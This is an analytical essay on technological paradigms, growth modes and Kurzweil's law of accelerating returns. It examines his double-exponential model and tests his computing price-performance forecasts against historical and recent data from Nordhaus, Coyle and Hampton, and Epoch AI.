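# Technological paradigms, accelerating returns and the growth modes of the whole economy

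## What do technological paradigm and growth mode mean?

A technological paradigm is a basic method of solving a technical problem, such as computing with vacuum tubes, that engineers improve until they exhaust its potential. A growth mode is a long period in which the output of the whole economy grows at a roughly constant rate, very different from the rates before and after it. The term "technological paradigm" comes from the economics of innovation and applies to single technologies, while "growth mode" applies to the world economy over thousands of years. Both terms describe growth in stages, and both appear in arguments that a "singularity", a break in human history caused by very fast technical change, is near.

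A growth mode is a much larger stage than a technological paradigm. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted five technologies behind the growth of computing: the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 United States census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found three modes of growth in world output over about two million years of human history, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The whole period since 1890 belongs to industry, so computing changed its basic technology four times within a single growth mode.

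### Growth rates, doubling times and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so that the yearly additions get bigger as the quantity does. That percentage is the growth rate. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, and it follows from the growth rate by a short formula:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate)

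An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (0.693 / 0.0296), and a technology improving at 41% a year doubles in about two (0.693 / 0.344). In the time the economy doubles once, the technology doubles more than eleven times and ends up about 3,000 times better.

Both rates are realistic. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, the world economy would double in about 20 and 23 years respectively. Rates of improvement vary far more between technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites work by Magee and colleagues in which they ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year, with each technology keeping roughly to its own rate. The slowest technologies improve about as fast as the world economy is growing now, and the fastest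 double their performance in under a year and a half.

No single method can improve like this forever. The usual picture of how it stops is the S-curve, a path of slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off near a limit. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate shrinks as the ceiling gets closer:

growth rate = r × (1 − x / L)

Here x is the present level, L is the ceiling and r is the rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, the technology grows at 99% of its starting rate. At half the ceiling it grows at half that rate, and at nine-tenths of the ceiling it grows at a tenth of it. Early growth is slow only in absolute terms, since the percentage rate is highest then. An engineer with only the early data would see an exponential and could not work out the ceiling from them. This is one way the steady rates that Magee and colleagues found can be compatible with S-curves.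 Another is that a broadly defined field of technology may contain several S-curves in a row.

Kurzweil's S-curves describe performance, but there is also an S-curve of adoption, which tracks how a product spreads from a few early buyers to nearly everyone. The two are easy to confuse, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) rightly distinguishes them. Rapid improvement can speed up a product's spread by making it more attractive, but some economists argue that it can also slow the spread, because buyers who expect a better model soon will wait for it.

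### What the two ideas measure

For computing, the main measure is price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, as instructions per second per $1,000. He preferred it to the number of transistors on a chip, the subject of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that this number was doubling about every two years. Price-performance also reflects improvements in computer design, and it can be used to compare a relay machine with a microchip, though they share almost no parts.

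For the economy, the measure is world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Because nobody kept such accounts for most of the past, he used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out early output from population estimates on the grounds that consumption per head had long stayed roughly constant. The figures for all but the last century or two therefore largely reflect population. Hanson expresses output as the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

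Price-performance is a ratio, while world product is a total, so a thousandfold rise in computing's price-performance doesn't determine how much people spend on computing. A sector's value share is its part of total spending or income in the economy, at current prices. If the price of a calculation halves and buyers run twice as many, their spending stays the same, and so does computing's value share if the rest of the economy is unchanged. Most sectors have small shares. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson noted that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each made up only a small percentage of activity in rich countries, and that manufacturing made up less than 10% of United States output. Wages, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of all income.

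Economists also want to know how much of growth comes from better methods and how much from simply using more workers and machines. Total factor productivity, output per unit of labour and capital combined, is their measure of the better methods. It is the A in the standard production function:

Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is capital, L is now labour, and the exponent a sets how strongly output responds to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* describes A as the term for how technology augments labour and capital. Economists don't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour. If a is one-third, which fits a wage share of two-thirds, and output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of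 the growth and labour for about 0.7. That leaves about 1.3 points for total factor productivity. A faster computer may show up in that remainder, or in K if statisticians count it as more capital.

### Technological paradigms

The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) established the term "technological paradigm" in economics with *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. He defined it as a model and a "'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", based on selected principles from the natural sciences and on selected material technologies. Finardi (2013), in *The technological paradigm of Nanosciences and Technologies*, quotes this definition and explains that economists had tended to treat innovation as either pushed by science or pulled by the market. Dosi was probably the first to go beyond those two models.

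The word "paradigm" came from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which described long stretches of "normal science", when researchers solve problems inside a shared framework, and occasional revolutions in which a new framework replaces the old one. Dosi saw something similar in engineering. *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1994) describes the engineers in a field as sharing a body of know-how (some of it never written down), a sense of how to improve things, and a basic design that they keep modifying. The path of improvement within a paradigm is a technological trajectory. For aircraft, one can trace it through measures such as wing load, take-off weight, speed and range.

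Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, call any advance along a trajectory "normal" progress, however large or fast, and reserve "radical innovation" for a change of paradigm. One of their examples is the move from vacuum tubes to solid-state components such as transistors. Tube designers had worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, miniaturisation and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered enormously, so engineers' priorities changed. Dosi and Yu add that changes of paradigm are not always this distinct, because new knowledge sometimes mixes with normal advances on the old knowledge base.

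*Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) draws on the economist Devendra Sahal to explain why a paradigm runs out. Sahal pointed out that an object cannot grow beyond a certain size without a change in its form and structure. The DC series of piston-engined propeller airliners consisted of scaled versions of one design, so it could not keep growing indefinitely. Jet propulsion eventually supplied the basis for a new paradigm. A new paradigm must at first compete with the effort and money already invested in the old technology, so it may trail for some time even if it has the most room to improve.

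Some economists use "paradigm" on a larger scale. Dosi and Yu count semiconductors and the internal combustion engine as paradigms. They distinguish this sense from the "techno-economic paradigm" of Carlota Perez and Christopher Freeman, which is a group of paradigms, such as those that make up electricity. The larger notion overlaps with that of a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, such as steam power, electricity or computers. Computing as a whole is a general-purpose technology, and the transistor is one paradigm in its history.

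Kurzweil defines a paradigm as "a method or approach to solving a problem", and his example, the shrinking of transistors on an integrated circuit, would fit Dosi's sense well enough. But Kurzweil ties the word more closely to growth. In his account, a paradigm delivers exponential growth until the method's potential is exhausted, and then a paradigm shift allows the growth to continue. He also uses the word very broadly. He says the first living cells "introduced the paradigm of biology", counts the arrival of a species that made technology as another paradigm shift, and claims that the rate of such shifts now doubles about every decade.

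That last claim is hard to test, because it is unclear how to count the origin of cells and a new type of switch on the same scale. The narrow sense gives stages with dates, but those stages do not get steadily shorter. Kurzweil dates the transistor to around 1947 and the integrated circuit to around 1958, so the transistor stage lasted about a decade, while integrated circuits have been in use for nearly seventy years.

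### Growth modes

Hanson starts from the idea that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the world economy were fundamental. The rest either made little difference to long-run growth or were changes that the existing mode would have produced anyway, in some form and at about that time. Steady growth within a mode may depend on a steady supply of new technologies, so the move from tubes to transistors could be one of the many improvements that kept the industrial mode growing at its usual pace.

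The doubling time of total output distinguishes one growth mode from another. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives doubling times of about a quarter of a million years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Farming grew some 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry some 60 times as fast as farming. By this standard, even a lasting rise in world growth from 3% to 4% a year would be a fluctuation within the industrial mode.

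Growth modes are also less certain than a change from one kind of switch to another, because they come from a curve that Hanson fitted to rough data. The result depends on the formula he used. One version gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, and another gives 6.3 years, with the economy still in the middle of a slow transition. Even the 15-year figure implies growth of 4.7% a year, well above the 3.1% to 3.5% that the International Monetary Fund reports. I don't count that gap against the basic idea, since it is tiny compared with a sixtyfold jump, but it means "roughly constant" has to be read loosely.

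| | Technological paradigm | Growth mode |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Performance of one kind of technology | Total output |
| Domain | One technical problem, such as computing | The whole world economy |
| Units | For computing, instructions per second per $1,000, after inflation | World product, in dollars after inflation or in people at subsistence level |
| How long it lasts | In computing, from about a decade (separate transistors) to nearly 70 years so far (integrated circuits) | About two million years (hunting), some 6,500 years (farming), two to three centuries so far (industry) |
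| What ends it | The method nears its limits and another overtakes it | A faster way of growing comes to dominate total output |
| What would count as a new one | A different basic method that draws on different knowledge, at whatever speed | A lasting change in the doubling time of world product, by a factor of 60 or more if the past is a guide |

Neither definition links technological paradigms to growth modes. Engineers could replace the integrated circuit next year without changing the doubling time of world product, and a new growth mode could in principle begin with a change in how people organise their work. Hanson does think that the two can be connected. He writes that processes that grow much faster than the economy are common, and that they almost always slow down as the size of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, he writes, one of them transforms the economy so thoroughly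 that total growth speeds up to match it. The question is when a change of technological paradigm produces a change of growth mode.

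## How does Kurzweil get accelerating returns from a series of S-curves?

Kurzweil argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so computing can go on improving after any single technology reaches its limits. He also argues that the improvement speeds up, because better computers help engineers design the next ones and because the world spends more and more on computing. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, technology improves exponentially, and at a rising rate, because each stage supplies tools for the next. The S-curves support only the claim about replacement. The acceleration has a separate source, which is easiest to see in the small mathematical model he published with the argument.

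### One S-curve after another

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short restatement of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains that research money moves into alternatives as a paradigm's S-curve levels off. By the time the old method nears its limit, the next one is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, so computer makers could switch to them.

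The new paradigm then starts its own S-curve, and the best technology available at each date traces an envelope curve over the series. Kurzweil holds that this envelope is exponential. Suppose each paradigm's ceiling is 1,000 times as high as the one before, which is about ten doublings. The envelope then doubles every two years if the ceilings come 20 years apart, and every four years if they come 40 years apart. For the envelope to be a steady exponential, new paradigms must arrive at regular intervals and bring the same proportional gain each time. For it to accelerate, they must come faster or bring bigger gains. The shape of an S-curve doesn't determine the interval or the gain, so Kurzweil has to get them from history.

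### Five paradigms and 49 machines

Kurzweil takes his historical evidence from computing. He gives an example for each of the four paradigms that followed the electromechanical census machines. The example for relays is the "Robinson", a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War. For vacuum tubes it is the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, for transistors the machines used in the first space launches, and for integrated circuits the personal computer to which he dictated the essay.

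Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards instead. He estimated that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2001.

These periods don't line up with the paradigms. The first runs from electromechanical machines through relays to early tube computers. The last speed-up, from a doubling every two years to one every year, came after 1966. The integrated circuit was already eight years old by then, and no new paradigm has replaced it since. So the plot is decent evidence that growth continued through changes of technology, but not that the changes caused the acceleration.

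Kurzweil also points out that computing took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding another million every day. This comparison adds little, since daily additions grow under any exponential. Only a falling doubling time shows that the growth rate has risen.

### The nested hierarchy

In Kurzweil's account, computing is one level of a hierarchy. The lowest level consists of improvements within a paradigm. For integrated circuits, these include smaller transistors and better designs, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the previous one. Computing grows through a succession of paradigms. It is one of many technologies, and technology is the latest stage of evolution.

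The step from components to computing is the best supported, because price-performance captures every kind of improvement. Tuomi objects in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that writers have stretched Moore's observation about chips to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Using price-performance avoids this common confusion.

To extend the argument from computing to technology in general, he cites more exponential trends. He says the power of wireless communication doubles every 10 to 11 months, and small devices shrink by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. Magnetic storage is a useful example because much of its progress came from mechanical and electromagnetic advances unrelated to Moore's law. But most of his examples come from information technology, and given the wide range of rates that Magee and colleagues found, they may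 not be typical.

The top of the hierarchy is far more speculative. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before. For instance, evolution produced DNA, and DNA-based organisms evolved brains.

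To show that the whole process accelerates, he plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall roughly on a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Each of these gaps is about half the time between the earlier event and the date of the book. Real acceleration could produce such a line, but so could a habit of picking milestones more densely near one's own time. Someone who picked milestones this way in 1800 might have drawn much the same line, ending in 1800.

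Kurzweil answers that the line also appears when he combines fifteen lists of events by different people. This rules out one person's quirk as the explanation, but not a bias that all the compilers share. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warns that more information survives about recent times and that recent events look more dramatic. Sandberg also reports that when the physicist Theodore Modis analyzed such a collection of turning points, he found that the best fit was one enormous S-curve with the present near its midpoint, so that change would slow down from here. Kurzweil replotted the same data and took them to support his ever-faster paradigm shifts. If the same data allow both readings, they are weak evidence about what comes next.

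### The model

Kurzweil's model is about computing alone. V stands for the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Better tools alone therefore make both knowledge and computer power grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

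To get the acceleration in his data, Kurzweil adds N, the world's spending on computing, and has it grow exponentially at a rate a. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing in use. With k for the combined constants, the equation becomes:

dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W

The growth rate of knowledge is k at the start and then rises by the same percentage every year, in step with spending. If W₀ is the knowledge at the start, the solution is:

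W = W₀ × exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, meaning that the growth rate rises exponentially. If spending stays flat, a is zero and growth is merely exponential. So in this model the tools produce exponential growth, and rising spending increases the growth rate. The model has no S-curves, ceilings or changes of paradigm. Kurzweil in effect assumes that successor paradigms always arrive in time to keep W growing smoothly.

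The formula printed in the 2001 essay is wrong. Kurzweil gives the solution in the form (C^(at))^(bt), where C, a and b are constants and t is time. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C^(abt²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas a double exponential's rises by the same percentage. The formula therefore grows faster than an exponential, but it isn't a double exponential and doesn't solve his equation. Sandberg's survey repeats the error, calling exp(Ct²) a "double exponential solution". Kurzweil printed the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book.

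The curve that he fitted to the machines was a double exponential all along:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The outer exponent counts powers of ten. Its growing part rises 3.4-fold over the century, from 6 in 1900 to 20.4 in 2000. In 1900 it is rising by 6 × ln 3.4 / 100, or about 0.073 powers of ten a year. A doubling is 0.301 powers of ten, so at that rate it takes 0.301 / 0.073, or about 4.1 years. For any later year, the doubling time is 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

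| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 18% | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 78% | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 118% | 0.9 years |

Averaged over Kurzweil's own periods, the curve gives a doubling time of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, close to the three and two years he reports. The acceleration is gradual, with the growth rate taking about 57 years to double. The record is so short that a double exponential is hard to distinguish from a curve that accelerates more slowly. If the growth rate rose in a straight line through his values for 1900 and 2000, the doubling time in 2025 would be 1.0 years instead of 0.9. The two curves differ substantially only later. By 2100, the doubling time would be over eight months with the straight-line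 growth rate and about four months with the double exponential.

Kurzweil forecast from the curve that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. But his figures for 2000 onwards count the simple calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary Pentium chip. He equated that factor with about six years of progress, though on his own curve it is nearly eight. The forecasts therefore don't simply extend the trend of the 49 machines, and comparing them with later computers requires first deciding what counts as a calculation.

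### How much does spending explain?

The fitted curve is exactly the model's solution with k at 16.9% a year and a at 1.2% a year. Since a is the growth rate of spending, the world's spending on computing should have grown by 1.2% a year, doubling in 57 years. It grew far faster. Kurzweil describes the computer industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects and puts its revenue at more than a trillion dollars by 2005. Even if those early projects had cost a billion dollars a year in total, which is surely too high, spending would have risen a thousandfold in about sixty years.

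In the model, the growth rate would also have risen a thousandfold, and by 2005 price-performance would have been doubling in less than a day. On Kurzweil's curve, the growth rate only about doubled over those sixty years. More spending may well speed up progress, but the model greatly overstates the effect. To match the curve, the growth rate would have to be proportional to spending raised to a power of about 0.1, so doubling the budget would speed up progress by about 7%.

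Kurzweil's equations also don't match his explanation in words. He writes that spending rises because computing becomes more cost-effective, which would make N depend on W. In the equations, N grows at its own fixed rate, and Sandberg asks why. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, the growth of knowledge would be proportional to W², and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* rejects this outcome on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect the equation to fail at some point, but a weaker reason to leave out a feedback that is central to the verbal argument, since an equation can describe growth well for decades before it breaks down.

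The assumption about tools matters just as much. Suppose knowledge grows according to dW/dt = W^φ, where φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Kurzweil's basic model is the case φ = 1. If φ is 0.5, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Exponentially growing spending would then restore exponential growth, at twice the growth rate of spending, but that rate would not keep rising. For any φ above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date even with constant spending.

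The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same sensitivity two years before Kurzweil's essay. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer power. When computers also do the research, power becomes infinite at a finite date. If power is instead proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model, it grows only exponentially, but if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, it again becomes infinite at a finite date.

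Kurzweil calls the proportional version conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec also started from the idea that innovations multiply, but came to think it too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more and more computing. Neither measured the relationship, although the result depends almost entirely on it.

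Kurzweil's second derivation of the double exponential leaves out spending and adds a term for network effects. He reasons that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as n × log n. The equation becomes dW/dt = W + W ln W, and its solution is W = exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1. The mathematics works, though the appendix leaves out the −1. But he introduces the extra term after remarking that the trends to date match a double exponential, so the term can't count as independent support for that trend.

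### Successors and limits

An S-curve describes how one method approaches its ceiling, but it doesn't show whether a better method exists to succeed it. To argue that one will appear, Kurzweil relies on the four times computing has already changed paradigms. He went further in remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), claiming that at least twenty paradigms were waiting to take over from Moore's law and that, although nobody could be sure which would win, "invariably there's one that does".

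Four successful handovers are evidence for the pattern, but too few to show that it holds "invariably". If each handover had only an 80% chance of success, four in a row would still succeed about 41% of the time. People also take an interest in computing because it has kept improving, which makes it a favourable case to study.

The envelope would bend even if a successor merely arrived late. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to follow, with carbon nanotubes as his favorite candidate. Silicon integrated circuits still do nearly all the world's computing. He could argue that stacking silicon chips in layers already counts as the sixth paradigm, but under Dosi's definition it looks more like normal progress, since the materials and the physics are largely the same. Kurzweil gives no rule for deciding which it is. He still kept the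 theory, and repeated it almost word for word in *celebrating* (2020), a web page for the fifteenth anniversary of his book.

S-curves can also add up to something other than an exponential, and Sandberg's survey has examples of growth both faster and slower than exponential. Meyer and Vallee found that fields such as power, speed and typesetting had grown faster than exponentially through a series of smaller S-curves. D. J. LePoire found that the subfields of physics had also followed rough S-curves, but judged that physics as a whole followed a larger S-curve with its midpoint in 1925.

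Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth eventually runs out of resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space. He replies that the resources of an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". One is the order that the process has already built up, which supplies tools for the next stage, such as the computer-aided design used for new chips. The other is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which provides new options to select from. In biology that means mutations and changing environments, and in technology it means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but by his calculations that limit is more than a century away.

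Kurzweil is probably right that physical limits are distant, and Sandberg agrees that a ceiling on knowledge is less obvious than a ceiling on material growth. But Sandberg adds that useful facts about nature may be finite and harder to find as more are known, in which case knowledge would also follow an S-curve.

The reply also doesn't address the limit on spending. N in the model is spending, which has to come out of the world's income even if tools and new options are nearly unlimited. If spending stopped growing, the doubling time would stop falling, however many new paradigms were available.

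## Did computing speed up each time its technology changed?

Computing did not speed up each time its technology changed. The rate of improvement jumped in the 1940s, when engineers moved from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. It did not rise when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, or when integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. The next clear speed-up came in the mid-1980s, well into the microprocessor era, and improvement has since slowed.

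### The cost of a calculation since 1850

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest careful record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using data on 253 devices. He rated each machine's computing power as a multiple of the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. Up to about 1944 he used the time a machine took to add, because almost all commercial machines did nothing else. For early computers he used formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine could handle. For recent ones he used suites of test programs, which included chess and image recognition. Errors could build up along the chain, so he checked it by having a 1.7 GHz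 Dell do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The two measures roughly agreed. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person on arithmetic alone and 410 billion times as fast on the chained index.

To get a cost, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. By this measure, computing power was about 7 trillion times cheaper in 2006 than in 1850, after inflation. (The paper's conclusion gives 2 trillion, which matches the gain in speed alone.)

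Nearly all of the gain came after the Second World War began. Nordhaus found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps a tenfold improvement on the skilled clerk. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, although the neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

This is quite different from Kurzweil's smooth curve, which shows price-performance rising about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. The early data are poor. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable figures for only 12 devices from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. But errors of that size could not hide a 6,000-fold gain.

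### Speed-ups and changes of technology

Nordhaus also estimated a separate trend for each decade after 1945. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly growth and doubling times. The technologies listed are based on his dates for the machines in his sample.

| Period | Technology | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mostly mechanical and electromechanical | 0.6% | over a century |
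| 1945–55 | Mostly vacuum tubes | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | Tubes, then transistors | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Mostly microprocessors | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 84% | 1.1 years |

Only two of the speed-ups, in 1945 and 1985, are statistically clear. The first coincides with several changes of technology, since relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived within a few years, and the data can't separate their effects.

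The second speed-up didn't coincide with a new technology. Nordhaus dates the microprocessor to 1971, and the decade from 1975 was the slowest since the war. He attributes the enormous gains of the following decades to improvements in an existing technology, with descendants of Intel's first microprocessor running on a computer architecture from 1946. The pace barely changed when transistors arrived in the late 1950s, and the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 years is well within the margin of error. Nordhaus doesn't treat the integrated circuit as a separate stage. Kurzweil dates it to around 1958, but the pace drifted down for more than twenty years after that.

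The burst of 1985 may have been a delayed effect of the microprocessor, if a new paradigm needs time to mature. But the transistor produced no delayed burst, and if the lag can be anything from zero to fourteen years, almost any speed-up will follow some new technology closely enough to count.

The figures for single decades are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. The typical machine in his sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because small personal computers had joined the mainframes. Some of the swing between decades may therefore reflect a change in the kind of computer he measured.

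### One jump or continuous acceleration?

The table sets its possible turning points in advance, ten years apart. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) compares whole curves instead. It uses six series, covering how much information engineers could store, transmit and process, and what each cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only the machines that set a record.

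Their main formula includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the slope, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential with a fixed doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when the formula gives infinite performance. The estimates of λ were clearly negative in all six series, so the team rejected the simple exponential. This supports Kurzweil, because it means the growth rate of information technology rose over more than a century.

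The team then tried two other curves that allow for acceleration: Kurzweil's double exponential, and a piecewise exponential, which has one doubling time up to some date and a shorter one after it. Both fitted about as well as the main formula. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the piecewise curve scored better than the main formula in five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse in four, but the gaps were too small to show which curve was best.

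If the piecewise curve is right, computing moved to a faster rate once, and its history gives no reason to forecast another increase. Nagy and colleagues chose not to interpret the turning points in their piecewise curves as technological revolutions. Their data came from a database published in 2006, just after the two fastest decades in Nordhaus's table, so later data are a good test of whether the doubling time has kept falling.

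### The trend since 2006

Computing did not speed up each time its technology changed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked the cost of computation up to 2022 and found that progress slowed for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The doubling time of their price-performance rose from about 1.5 years in 2000–2005 to 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and 21 years in 2015–2022.

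Part of the explanation is physical. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without overheating it. When power stopped falling in proportion to size, the speed of individual processors stalled, which looks like the upper part of an S-curve.

Graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits them to AI. They did better, but their progress slowed too. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply a doubling time of 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

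Progress has since picked up. The research group Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast performance per dollar is growing for AI hardware. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gives a rate that implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers 2023 to 2025 and gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on, estimates growth of 49% a year, or a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3.

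Even this recent growth was uneven, with price-performance rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The doubling time in the second period was close to the 0.9 years on Kurzweil's curve. But Blackwell chips are still integrated circuits, so by the narrow definition this faster growth also happened within a paradigm. From early 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI found a 2.5-fold gain, while Kurzweil's curve rises more than eightfold.

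According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. Better price-performance contributes a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending by buyers contributes the remaining factor of about 1.7. This growth is therefore not evidence that the technology itself is improving faster.

### The level Kurzweil expected for 2025

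Kurzweil's curve gives roughly 50,000 trillion (10^16.7) calculations per second per $1,000 for 2025. The comparison with real chips depends on the type of calculation, because a chip can do more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers used. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 trillion of these bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 175 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or 88 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

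Kurzweil's figure is between about 290 and 570 times higher. His curve passed the actual 2025 level in 2016 or 2017, so the chips were about nine years behind it. If anything, the comparison favors him, because Epoch AI uses theoretical peak speeds and the price of the chip without the rest of the computer, and AI chips are built for the kind of simple neural-network calculation he had in mind. Even Google's TPU v6e, the best value of the main chips in Epoch AI's data, falls short of his figure by a factor of about 110. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, includes his own updated list of machines, and *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that this list puts 2023 about a hundredfold below his earlier forecast.

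The hundredfold allowance for cheaper neural-network calculations in his figures from 2000 onwards is a possible defence, but it can't make his curve fit both 2000 and 2023. Without the allowance, the curve gives about 110 trillion conventional calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, which is close to the roughly 79 trillion per $1,000 of a $270 AMD graphics card released that year. The curve already matches the conventional computers of the late 1990s without any allowance, so dividing it by 100 to fit 2023 would make it far too low for 2000.

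### Which machines, and whose boundaries?

The AMD card comes from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve. It argues that studies of the last decade or two capture only one paradigm as it flattens out, and so miss the acceleration the next will bring. A short window can mislead, but Nordhaus's covers 150 years, and his fastest decade still falls in the middle of a paradigm. A former chip designer who replied to the post also found a slowdown among the cheapest machines of each period. A hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the one that ended with the AMD card took eleven.

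Other defenders use long-run charts of the best machines. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), by the investor Steve Jurvetson, puts the doubling time at one year for the past 35 years. That rate implies 34 doublings between 1988 and 2022, but joining Nordhaus's rates to Coyle and Hampton's for GPUs gives only about 23. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but they differ by eleven doublings, a factor of about 2,000.

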